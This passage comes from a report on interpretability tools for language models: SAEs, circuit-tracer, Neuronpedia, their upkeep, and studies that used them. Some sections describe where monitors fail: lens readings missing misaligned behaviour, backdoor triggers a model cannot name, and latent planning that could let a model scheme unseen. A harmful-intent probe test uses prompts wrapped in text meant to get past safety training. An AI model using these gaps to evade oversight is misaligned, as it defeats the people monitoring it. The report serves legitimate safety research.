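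A word can also appear in the lens without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the task. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Claude still wrote in fluent Spanish after the same replacement when they asked it to continue the passage.

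The opposite error, in which the lens misses something the model is doing, is more serious for safety work. Claude can keep track of the length of a line of text and break it at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. A model that had misbehaved often enough in training might do so just as automatically, and a monitor that searched the readings for words like "deceive" would find nothing. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the lens is enough to catch misaligned behaviour. The roughly 25 token directions that are typically active at once account for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

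Gurnee and colleagues also tried the oracle lens, a compromise between the two tools, on Claude Haiku 4.5. One model proposes short phrases, and another converts them into template directions that must add up to the original activation. The second model stays fixed while the first is trained, so the two cannot adapt to each other's mistakes as the halves of an NLA can. They suspect that this reduces confabulation but have not shown it. The phrases explain about 31% of the variance, measured somewhat differently than for NLAs. The method requires training two extra models.

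All of these methods may fail on information that a model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on planted behaviour. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when researchers can detect it in the activations by other means. An SAE or a linear probe might do better there, because neither requires the model to put the information into words.

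## Hosting, software libraries and upkeep

Google DeepMind put the weights for Gemma Scope 2 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a tutorial notebook on Google's Colab service. The interactive demo is on Neuronpedia, whose small team turned files of numbers into pages that people can read and query. OpenAI and Anthropic have also relied on that team.

### From weights to a usable tool

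Besides code to load an SAE's weights, users need example passages and a label for each feature. Producing the passages and labels requires running the model on a large body of text. For one Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 262,144 features, Neuronpedia used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. Neuronpedia based the layout of its feature pages on SAE Vis, a program in which Callum McDougall reproduced the pages Anthropic had published for its own SAEs.

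This work can take much longer than uploading the weights. Gemma Scope 2 came out in December 2025. When Hanna and colleagues made circuit-tracer compatible with its transcoders on 8 January, the library could display graphs only for the 270M models and some of the 1B ones, because the others still lacked files of example activations. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and labels for some models at the end of that month. The gap was longer for the first Gemma Scope, whose SAEs for the 27B model got their pages in November 2025, 15 months after the release, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

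An unusual model can also require new methods. In OpenAI's weight-sparse model, a neuron's negative activations carry meaning as well as its positive ones, so Lin and colleagues designed a page that shows both. Because the model was trained only on Python, their existing labelling methods gave unhelpful descriptions such as "snippets of code", so they wrote a more specific method. They also had to simplify a Python dataset, because ordinary code contains comments and names with words the model never learned.

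### One user's path from a prompt to local code

A researcher who wants to know how Gemma 3 27B handles loops in code can type a few lines of JavaScript into Neuronpedia's search page. The site runs the model and an SAE on the code and lists the most active features.

One candidate might be feature 46012 at layer 53. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, labelled it "for and let loops with j", and the label has no score. The page shows that nearly all the tokens the feature makes more likely are forms of the letter j, including similar letters in Arabic, Devanagari and Thai script. The tokens it makes less likely include "Jasper", "Jade" and "Jeanne". The feature may therefore have more to do with writing j on its own than with loops. The researcher can check by entering a loop that uses a different letter and seeing whether the feature is still active.

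The next step is a steering test, in which the researcher chooses a strength and the site generates a reply with the feature's direction added to the activations at that strength. If the model starts naming its variables j, the direction affects the output. Neuronpedia's Python package can run these tests from a script, including with directions that users supply. In the package's example, a script uploads a "dinosaurs" direction for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, prompts the model for a one-sentence story, and receives the steered reply with a link for sharing it.

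Larger experiments soon reach the site's limits. Lin and Chanin write that each user can make 120 NLA requests an hour by default, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that rate, a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours. Researchers can ask for a higher limit by email, which Lin said in 2025 was free. Confidential prompts are another reason not to use the hosted page. Under Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site saves the results of searches and steering tests to avoid recomputing them. The results stay on Neuronpedia's servers, though other users can't browse them unless someone shares the link.

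Researchers can continue on their own hardware by copying the SAE's exact name from the feature page and loading the SAE with SAELens, a Python library for training and using SAEs. Decode Research's *SAELens* shows how to load one for Gemma 2 2B with a single command that specifies the release, the SAE and the processor to use. The researcher's own program then passes activations to the SAE and gets back feature strengths. The documentation links to Colab notebooks on loading an SAE, interpreting its features and training a new one. Hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the code, since the weights of Gemma 3 27B take up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, far more than a typical graphics card holds.

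### Neuronpedia, SAELens and Decode Research

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using OpenAI's data and code. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site was a game for a time, in which players wrote explanations of neurons. They submitted more than 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to focus on services for researchers. In March 2025 he published the site's code and more than 4 terabytes of data.

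Neuronpedia and SAELens both belong to Decode Research. David Chanin, the lead author of "A is for Absorption", develops SAELens. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, researchers do the research and Neuronpedia does "everything else", including visualisation, tooling and hosting.

| Developer | Tools on Neuronpedia | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 | Remaining pages and labels for Gemma Scope 2, which has over 64 million features on the site |
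| Anthropic and its fellows | Circuit tracer, Assistant Axis, NLAs, HeadVis, J-lens | All except the circuit tracer; by July, ready-made J-lenses for 36 models |
| OpenAI | Two sets of SAEs for GPT-2 small, weight-sparse model | Viewer for the weight-sparse model |
| Alibaba | Part of Qwen-Scope | SAEs for one layer in each of three models |

Neuronpedia also hosts work by universities, start-ups and individuals, which helps fill gaps in the developers' coverage. For example, Google DeepMind's two suites cover no models later than Gemma 3, but the site has SAEs for Gemma 4 that Chanin contributed.

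In August 2026, Decode Research released interp-engine, the software that now runs models for Neuronpedia. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly, normally exposes only the residual stream, while slower libraries let researchers access more of the model. interp-engine extends vLLM so that users can read and change activations at 34 points, which have the same names in every model. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model, it processes over 40 times as much text per second as Hugging Face's Transformers library. In a demonstration of the J-lens on the same model, it finished a single reply about seven times faster. Lin says the extra speed lets Neuronpedia raise its usage limits and host larger models.

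The team compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other software on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix several errors in the other programs. Lin expects to keep maintaining interp-engine because Neuronpedia depends on it. Companies have less incentive to maintain the code behind a finished paper.

Donations and grants fund this work. Neuronpedia carries no advertisements, and its 2025 terms mention no plans to make money. Its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro Inc., receives and administers donations on its behalf. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the list, and the site it helps fund presents its tools alongside its competitors'. There is no sign that Anthropic's funding has affected what the site hosts, but five of the nine releases currently featured are from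 Anthropic or its fellows.

### Which releases still get updates

OpenAI put Transformer Debugger on GitHub in March 2024. The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms dates the last recorded change to 4 June, less than three months later. SourcePulse's *transformer-debugger*, a directory entry from February 2026, still listed the project as inactive. In April 2026, SourcePulse's *sparse_autoencoder* listed the last change to OpenAI's SAE code as "1 year ago", which probably means between one and two years earlier.

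GPT-2 small hasn't changed since 2019, so its SAEs don't go out of date, but the code that uses them can stop working when the packages it relies on change. Transformer Debugger also needs files from OpenAI's online storage, so it depends on OpenAI to keep them available.

Neuronpedia has kept some of OpenAI's work usable. Its *GPT2-Small* offers OpenAI's 2024 SAEs alongside tools added in November 2026, and visitors can still run new text through the SAEs. Visitors can also browse the features in an older OpenAI set from December 2023, but they could not run their own prompts on it when Neuronpedia last described it.

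By contrast, circuit-tracer had five new versions between 8 January and 18 April 2026, and in July Neuronpedia thanked Michael Hanna, one of the library's two original developers, for keeping it up to date. Anthropic started the project, but in February it officially became part of Decode Research, an outside organisation. Volunteers contributed some of the main additions, including the option to trace any direction a user chooses instead of only output tokens.

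Some of the updates corrected results. Transcoders with a skip connection have two outputs, one from their features and one from an added linear path. The old code ignored the linear path when it calculated how much of an MLP's output was unexplained. If the MLP's output were 10, with 6 from the features and 3 from the linear path, the unexplained error would be 1, but the code would have reported 4. Graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with these transcoders therefore looked less complete than they were. Hanna and colleagues fixed this six days after the version that introduced Gemma 3 support.

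The installation instructions in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* show that the package named "circuit-tracer" on PyPI, Python's public package index, comes from an outside developer's copy of the code. Someone who installs it by name may miss recent changes by Decode Research, including fixes.

SAELens changes even faster. Its release notes list five versions in six days in October 2025 (SAELens, 2025). Volunteers help Chanin with this library too. Frequent releases bring fixes and support for new SAEs, but a study may be hard to reproduce if the researchers don't record which version they used.

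### A loader that left out two steps

SAELens is actively maintained, but version 6.44.2 did not fully handle Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. These SAEs need a JumpReLU threshold, which switches weak features off, and a rescaling of the activations. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, which tested whether SAE features could control a model's refusals, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that SAELens applied neither automatically, so they had to write that part of the code themselves.

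The rescaling brings activations to a standard average length, the square root of the number of dimensions *d*:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{scaled}} = \mathbf{x} \times \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\text{average length of the activations}}$$

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the target length is 64. If the activations have an average length of 16, the code should multiply them by 4 before passing them to the SAE. A feature that then scores 0.6 is active because it exceeds the threshold of 0.3555. Without the rescaling, the same feature would score only 0.15 (ignoring the encoder's constants) and would wrongly be switched off. Removing the threshold would leave on many features that should be inactive, including some with scores as low as 0.1.

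The average must also exclude the start-of-text marker, whose activation is abnormally long. If nine ordinary activations have length 16 and the marker's has length 200, including the marker raises the average from 16 to 34.4. The multiplier then falls from 4 to about 1.9, so the feature scores only 0.28 and is switched off again.

Luo and colleagues report that omitting any of these steps produces degenerate feature activations and uninterpretable steering results. Because the program still returns numbers, a researcher could conclude that SAE features don't control refusals when the real problem was the loading code. One precaution is to run the SAE on ordinary text before starting an experiment and compare its L0 and reconstruction error with the published figures.

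### What the licences allow

When a developer stops maintaining its code, others can take it over only if the licence allows it. OpenAI's two repositories, SAELens and Neuronpedia all use the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The fundraising page *Decode* says Neuronpedia's data is MIT-licensed too. Gemma Scope's CC-BY-4.0 licence also allows reuse and adaptation, with credit to Google.

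Even when anyone is allowed to maintain a tool, no one may choose to. By spring 2025, people had copied Transformer Debugger's GitHub repository 244 times, but many copies of this kind are never developed further.

### What depends on one small organisation

Decode Research now houses the most widely used website for these tools, the standard library for loading SAEs and the main library for tracing circuits. Lin is the primary contributor to Neuronpedia, whose code was still in his personal GitHub account in April 2026, with 72 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms. The workload is heavy for a small team. In June 2025, just after the site received a record 100,000 automated requests in a day, Lin apologised for a backlog of unreviewed code from volunteers.

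Hosted services can close. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, deprecated its SAE demo and API in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire's SAE for the larger Llama 3.3 70B remains on Neuronpedia. If Neuronpedia also closed, researchers could still download weights from Hugging Face, but they would lose the live queries and shared links, a loss that would most affect people without suitable hardware.

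Lin has reduced this risk by letting others run their own copy of the site. Anyone can also download many of its labels and example texts, although Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* says that full exports exist only for some SAEs and that the team is gradually adding others. When he opened the code, Lin said the biggest risk was that it might not be documented or organised well enough for people to use. A replacement would also need money for processors and for staff who could add new models. Frontier developers could make the tools less dependent on Neuronpedia by publishing feature labels and example texts with the weights, so that another host would not have to regenerate them.

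## What outside researchers have done with the tools

It is hard to say how many people use these tools. The easiest figure to find is a project's star count on GitHub, where developers share code. A star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add in one click. Transformer Debugger had 4,075 stars in April 2025, according to ecosyste.ms. Circuit-tracer had 2,210 when it was two months old, according to SourcePulse's *circuit-tracer by safety-research*. OpenAI's SAE code for GPT-2 small had 589 in June 2026.

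The long-inactive Transformer Debugger has the most stars of any release, but none of the nine studies described below uses it. Stars probably reflect how many people heard about a release and liked the idea.

Counts for trained weights are much lower. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, which holds SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, had 14 likes on Hugging Face in September 2025. Chanin and colleagues had published their work on absorption in Gemma Scope a year earlier, so likes are a poor guide to research use. McDougall and colleagues split the Gemma Scope 2 tools into separate repositories by model, so the count for any one repository covers only some of the users.

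Download counts would be a better guide, but they are also flawed. A script that fetches an SAE on every new machine inflates the total, and people who use only Neuronpedia's website aren't counted. PyPI's figures for circuit-tracer would also exclude users of the main library, because the PyPI package of that name is an outside developer's copy.

Signs of effort are more informative. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai / sparse_autoencoder issue stats* lists 14 issues (bug reports, questions and requests) from 12 people, so about a dozen users had looked at OpenAI's SAE code closely enough to write in. People also put some effort into making almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia in circuit-tracer's first two weeks, though that total doesn't distinguish researchers from curious visitors. Some projects may never become papers. Neuronpedia lists one by Michael J. Kenney that applies network-motif analysis,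 a search for small recurring patterns of connection, to attribution graphs.

### Citing a tool and depending on it

A citation count would come closer to measuring research use, but it would not distinguish papers that use the released tools from papers that only build on the published method. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), for example, cite Anthropic's circuit-tracing paper in *DifFRACT* because they adapted its method to image generators. They trained their own transcoders and designed their own procedure for building graphs, so they did not need the released library or weights.

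*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, depends on the circuit-tracer library, the weights of Gemma 2 2B and the published pages that describe the transcoder features. Friedman and Song ran circuit-tracer on the model with a published cross-layer transcoder of 426,000 features. They then changed one fact in the model's weights, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and looked for features whose role in the graph changed. The edit made the transcoder a noticeably worse approximation of the model on prompts about the changed fact. They kept the transcoder anyway, because retraining it would have broken the match between its features and the published pages.

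Here, a study depends on a release if, without it, the researchers would have had to change the model, method or scale of their work. This holds even if they would have found another way to reach the same result. Many studies depend on one part of a release and replace another.

### Planning a word ahead

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked whether a language model can choose a later word in advance and shape the words before it to fit. They call this latent planning because the model never writes the plan down. Their safety concern is that a model that can plan internally could scheme, meaning pursue a hidden aim, without leaving anything in its text for a monitor to catch.

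Earlier researchers had mostly trained probes to predict future words from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is not enough to show that the model plans. If a model always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many of the coming numbers, but the task needs no planning. They count a model as planning only if a representation inside it causes it to output the planned word later (forward planning) and the same representation causes it to write a lead-up that suits the word (backward planning).

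The simplest test used English articles. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. A second task used "is" and "are", and a third used the Spanish articles "el" and "la". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the 14B model did as well on "an", and the two smallest models always wrote "a". On the "is" and "are" task, smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog" even though they had worked out the right number.

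In the 14B model's attribution graph, features for "accountant" were already active on the word "is". They fed other features that promote "accountant", which in turn fed features that promote the right article. To test this at scale, Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule for finding planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts. The researchers switched these features off where a model had chosen correctly and multiplied them by five where it had chosen wrongly. Switching them off harmed performance on "an", and boosting them improved it drastically. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models write by default. Boosting random features did not help.

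The feature for "accountant" might favour "an" without any intermediate step, if its direction happens to lie close to the direction for "an". To rule this out, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test with all the other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, so the features for articles must carry much of the influence.

Longer plans were rarer. Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time and often represented it in advance, but even they seldom shaped the line to reach it. When the researchers steered models towards a chosen word in prose, they found some evidence both of representing the word in advance and of shaping the text to reach it, with more of this planning in larger models.

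This is good evidence for planning one word ahead. The claim about scale is less secure, because the 14B model was the only one that both succeeded consistently and had transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen could test the 32B model only by observing its behavior. The released tools made the study possible but limited the size of model it could examine internally. The study isn't strictly outside research, because Hanna, one of circuit-tracer's original developers, did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program, and Ameisen works at Anthropic.

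### Finding mistakes in a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a wrong step leaves a recognisable trace in the attribution graph. The team is from Meta and the University of Edinburgh and is independent of Anthropic.

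The researchers trained their own transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and used circuit-tracer's code to compute a graph for each reasoning step. They kept only the parts of each graph responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarised those parts in a fixed list of numbers. The list covered how many features were active at each layer, how strong they were, how densely they were connected and how confident the model was in its next token. They then trained a standard classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct. For the two artificial tasks, a program checked each step. For GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, a larger Llama model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its verdicts by hand.

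The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the chance, in percent, that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the graph method would flag if set to catch 95% of wrong steps.

| Task | Graph method | Best other method | Linear probe | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
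| True-or-false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 52.9 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 54.2 | 37% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 62.6 | 55.9 | 80% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the other methods missed. The probes did surprisingly badly, perhaps because they used an average over all the tokens in a step, which could hide a mistake at a single token. The researchers also tried using only the last token, which worked slightly worse.

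The method still raises far too many false alarms to use as a working monitor. Only about 0.2% of the steps in the true-or-false task were wrong. In 10,000 steps, a monitor set to catch 95% of errors would find 19 of the 20 wrong steps and also flag about 7,900 correct ones. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for practical use and present it as a scientific instrument. They also found that the signs of error differed greatly between tasks, so a classifier trained on arithmetic can't be trusted to check another kind of reasoning.

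Zhao and colleagues used their analysis to pick individual transcoder features, changed them, and corrected some of the model's faulty steps. This is closer to debugging than to detection, since they could not have learned where to intervene from a probe. However, the errors were ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and logic, and a model that reasons correctly towards a bad end might leave no such trace, so the study is relevant to alignment mainly for its method.

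The paper relied only partly on the release. Circuit-tracer didn't come with transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, but a team at Meta had the resources to train them. The team published the transcoders, which other users can now load in circuit-tracer.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra, an independent researcher, studied how this affects the model's features. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and compared each with the original, using the same Gemma Scope 2 SAEs throughout.

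The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. These are the results at layer 22 of 26, at the end of training, with the widest SAE Chopra used:

| Training task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.968 | 0.708 |
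| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the model that a comparison of raw activations hides. The SAE may instead be exaggerating small changes. Suppose two features each have a score of 1.1 and a threshold of 1.0, so both are active. After training, the scores are 1.2 and 0.99. The similarity between the old and new scores is 0.995, but the second feature is now off, so the similarity of the feature strengths drops to 0.71. Random changes of the same size would be a useful baseline because they would also push some features across their thresholds.

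To find out which features had changed, Chopra then extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, added each one to the original model's activations, and recorded which features switched on or off. He took a label for each affected feature from Neuronpedia and used GPT-5.4-mini to sort the labels into seven groups, such as code, reasoning and safety. Fine-tuning also affected some features that had no evident connection to the task.

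The most interesting claim for alignment is that safety training acts unusually early in the model. At layer 7, refusal training produced three directions that flipped an unusual number of features, compared with one for each of the other tasks. By similarity scores, however, refusal training changed layer 7 slightly less than training on logical inference or word problems did, and it changed layer 22 far more than layer 7. The claim also rests on one small model and one set of refusal examples. It is worth testing on a larger model because it might help explain why safety training is sometimes easy to undo.

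Chopra had no institutional backing, and the study depended heavily on the release. It needed nine trained SAEs for a recent chat model and labels for their features, and both were available for free.

### Keeping an assistant on its subject

In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026), both at a company called Mercity, built a monitor that classifies the topic of every token while the model is still writing. An operator could use it to catch the point where a reply goes off topic, such as when a telephone company's billing assistant starts giving legal advice instead of discussing invoices and refunds. Most monitors that run during generation only classify text as harmful or not, while this one distinguishes seven business topics.

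Mallagundla and Patel trained small networks to predict the topic of a conversation from Gemma Scope 2 SAE features. They had GPT-5.6 Luna write 10,000 conversations with known topics, most of which moved between several topics, and passed them through Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They kept 150 features from each of the last ten layers, which gave the networks 1,500 numbers as input. A model computes the same activations for a passage whether it reads or writes it, so they could train the networks on finished text and use them to monitor live replies.

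The monitors that used features chosen for how well they separated the topics scored between 94.9% and 96.8% on held-out conversations, on a measure that balances missed tokens against false labels. In replies that Gemma wrote, they assigned between 90% and 98% of tokens to a topic the user had asked about. These replies had no token-by-token labels, so the second figure does not measure whether the monitor detected each change of topic at the right moment. The monitor also had no label for text outside its seven topics. When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk, it mostly labeled them as news, which is a serious gap in a tool meant to catch digressions.

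Mallagundla and Patel also trained the same networks on raw activations instead of SAE features. Accuracy was about the same, and the most accurate monitor for the 4B model, at 97.5%, used raw activations. They consider smaller monitors the SAE's main advantage. On the 4B model, monitors that used a fixed set of SAE features had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those without an SAE. But the SAE monitors also need the parts of the SAEs that compute the chosen features, which add 3.8 million parameters and bring the totals to about 5.2 to 7.4 million. All the monitors are tiny compared with the 4-billion-parameter model, and for the type of network that did best, using SAE features reduces the total only from 9.7 to 7.4 million parameters and lowers accuracy by two points.

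The other advantage is that each input is a feature an operator can look up, which may help them understand a false alarm. The study uses Gemma Scope 2, but its main result does not depend on it. The study is mostly about product quality, though its method of training on finished text would also work for a safety monitor.

### Reading attribution graphs with less labour

A researcher can spend one to two hours annotating one attribution graph by hand, mostly working out which features belong together. Several outside teams have tried to automate this step.

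In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) at Stanford used Gemma Scope's transcoders and circuit-tracer. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from example texts on Neuronpedia and then sort the descriptions into groups, which costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one. They tested the method on 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and in 97 it produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the structure earlier work had found.

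They also used it to look for surprising results. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a second model pick out the ten most interesting, and found two worth reporting. In one, the prompt described a highway and ended with "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". Two results from 1,000 graphs is a low yield, but the search takes few enough resources to be practical.

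*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by their behaviour, because descriptions can mislead. Birardi and Paulo wrote a few variations on each prompt and recorded where every feature was active. Across the variations, one feature was active on several small words that came just before "capital", so its role was to prepare the model to produce that word, not to respond to the word "is", as it had first seemed.

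They tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. For two US states, they suppressed the groups for the first and boosted those for the second, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. The swap worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for the features with the most influence in the graph. It worked for 41.7% of questions about company founders but only 18.9% of those about painters. These figures count a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for the best strength, so a user who tried a single setting should expect fewer successes. The random features also had a search for the best strength but only three attempts per pair, which gives the labelled groups some advantage, though probably not enough to explain so large a gap on the state capitals. Where human labels existed,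 the automatic groups did about as well, succeeding 40 times out of 49, compared with 38 for the human-labelled groups.

Friedman and Song included Birardi and Paulo's grouping rules in their own software, so outsiders are starting to build on one another's work as well as on the developers'. They also tested the features that changed after an edit, with mixed results. Across 24 edited facts, boosting the features that had appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for boosting the same number of the graph's most influential features. The two ways of choosing features worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer.

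### Images

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Gemma 3 4B as it answered questions about pictures. They trained new transcoders on a mixture of plain text, captioned photographs and visual questions, and found that features combining a thing's appearance with its meaning appeared only in the higher layers. One case study examines why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. People still had to work out the circuits manually, which was harder than with text because a feature may respond to an image patch with no obvious name.

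Mazur and colleagues moved further from the original setting by studying FLUX.1, which turns a written prompt into an image over several steps. Building a single graph can take about 40 minutes on an Nvidia H100 processor. The researchers looked at roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find their case studies, so the published examples are a selection. They tested these examples in ten experiments, in which annotators judged pairs of images without knowing which one came from the altered model. Changing features chosen from a graph corrected the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour more often than changing only the most obvious feature did.

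### How much of the work bears on alignment

| Study | What it used from the releases | Bearing on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Library and transcoders | Hidden planning, tested on grammar and rhyme |
| Zhao and colleagues | Library's graph code | A way to detect reasoning errors |
| *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* | SAEs and feature labels | Safety training, one of four tasks |
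| Mallagundla and Patel | SAEs | A monitoring method, tested on business topics |
| Patel and colleagues | Library, transcoders, example texts | Better tools |
| Birardi and Paulo | Transcoders, hosted graphs | Better tools |
| Friedman and Song | Library, transcoders, feature pages | Better tools |
| Yang and colleagues | Published method | General interpretability |
| Mazur and colleagues | Published method | General interpretability |

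Only the first four of the nine papers have some bearing on alignment, even on a generous reading, and one of those is partly Anthropic's own work. None of the nine caught a model deceiving anyone or concealing what it knew. Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, and they exclude studies that test whether the tools can be trusted, which matter for alignment in a different way. When Anthropic released circuit-tracer, it hoped for applications that explain model behaviour and for extensions that improve the tools. Of the seven studies here that involve attribution graphs, five are mainly extensions.

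The choice of models probably explains part of this. The three studies on reading graphs all use Gemma 2 2B, which has good free transcoders and runs on modest hardware. It is also a base model, so it is well suited to studying how models recall capital cities but poorly suited to studying refusals or deception. Gemma Scope 2 covers larger chat models, but the largest models in the two studies here that used it had 1 and 4 billion parameters.

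## What independent tests found about the tools' reliability

Most of the studies so far assumed that the released tools work, but other researchers have used the same releases to check. When a developer publishes only a paper, a critic who rebuilds the method and gets poor results cannot easily tell whether the method or the rebuilding is at fault. Published weights remove that doubt because critics can test the developer's own version. Three early 2025 tests of SAEs all used Gemma Scope, so they evaluated SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained itself and considered good enough to publish.

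Google DeepMind's own interpretability team, including several people who had built Gemma Scope, ran the first test. Two of them also worked on the second, which MIT researchers led. The third came mainly from Stanford.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They chose a practical task because nobody knows a model's true features, so nobody can check an SAE against them directly. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, they should make some hard task possible, or at least easier.

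The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe restricted to a few recognisable features should pick up fewer of these differences.

The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 prompts of different kinds for the final test. Some harmful requests came with added text meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for its word count. The final test used added text and disguises that were not in the training data. All the probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

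The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kinds. But it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected it to have an advantage.

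The gap might have arisen because Gemma Scope's SAEs had never been trained on a chat model's own replies, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of activations instead of the original activations. For the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

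The implications for SAEs in general are less clear. "Harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of features for it. Or the right features may exist in the model but be missing from the SAE. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct, and in hindsight they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here. These findings, along with similar results from other groups, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

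The work still improved the next release, Gemma Scope 2, which adopted two of its methods nine months later. Smith and colleagues had recommended training an SAE on ordinary text and then on some chat data, and had tested a penalty on features that are active too often.

### Classification in 113 datasets

One task may have suited SAEs badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The researchers used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

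For each dataset, the researchers ranked SAE features by how much their average strength differed between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and small neural networks.

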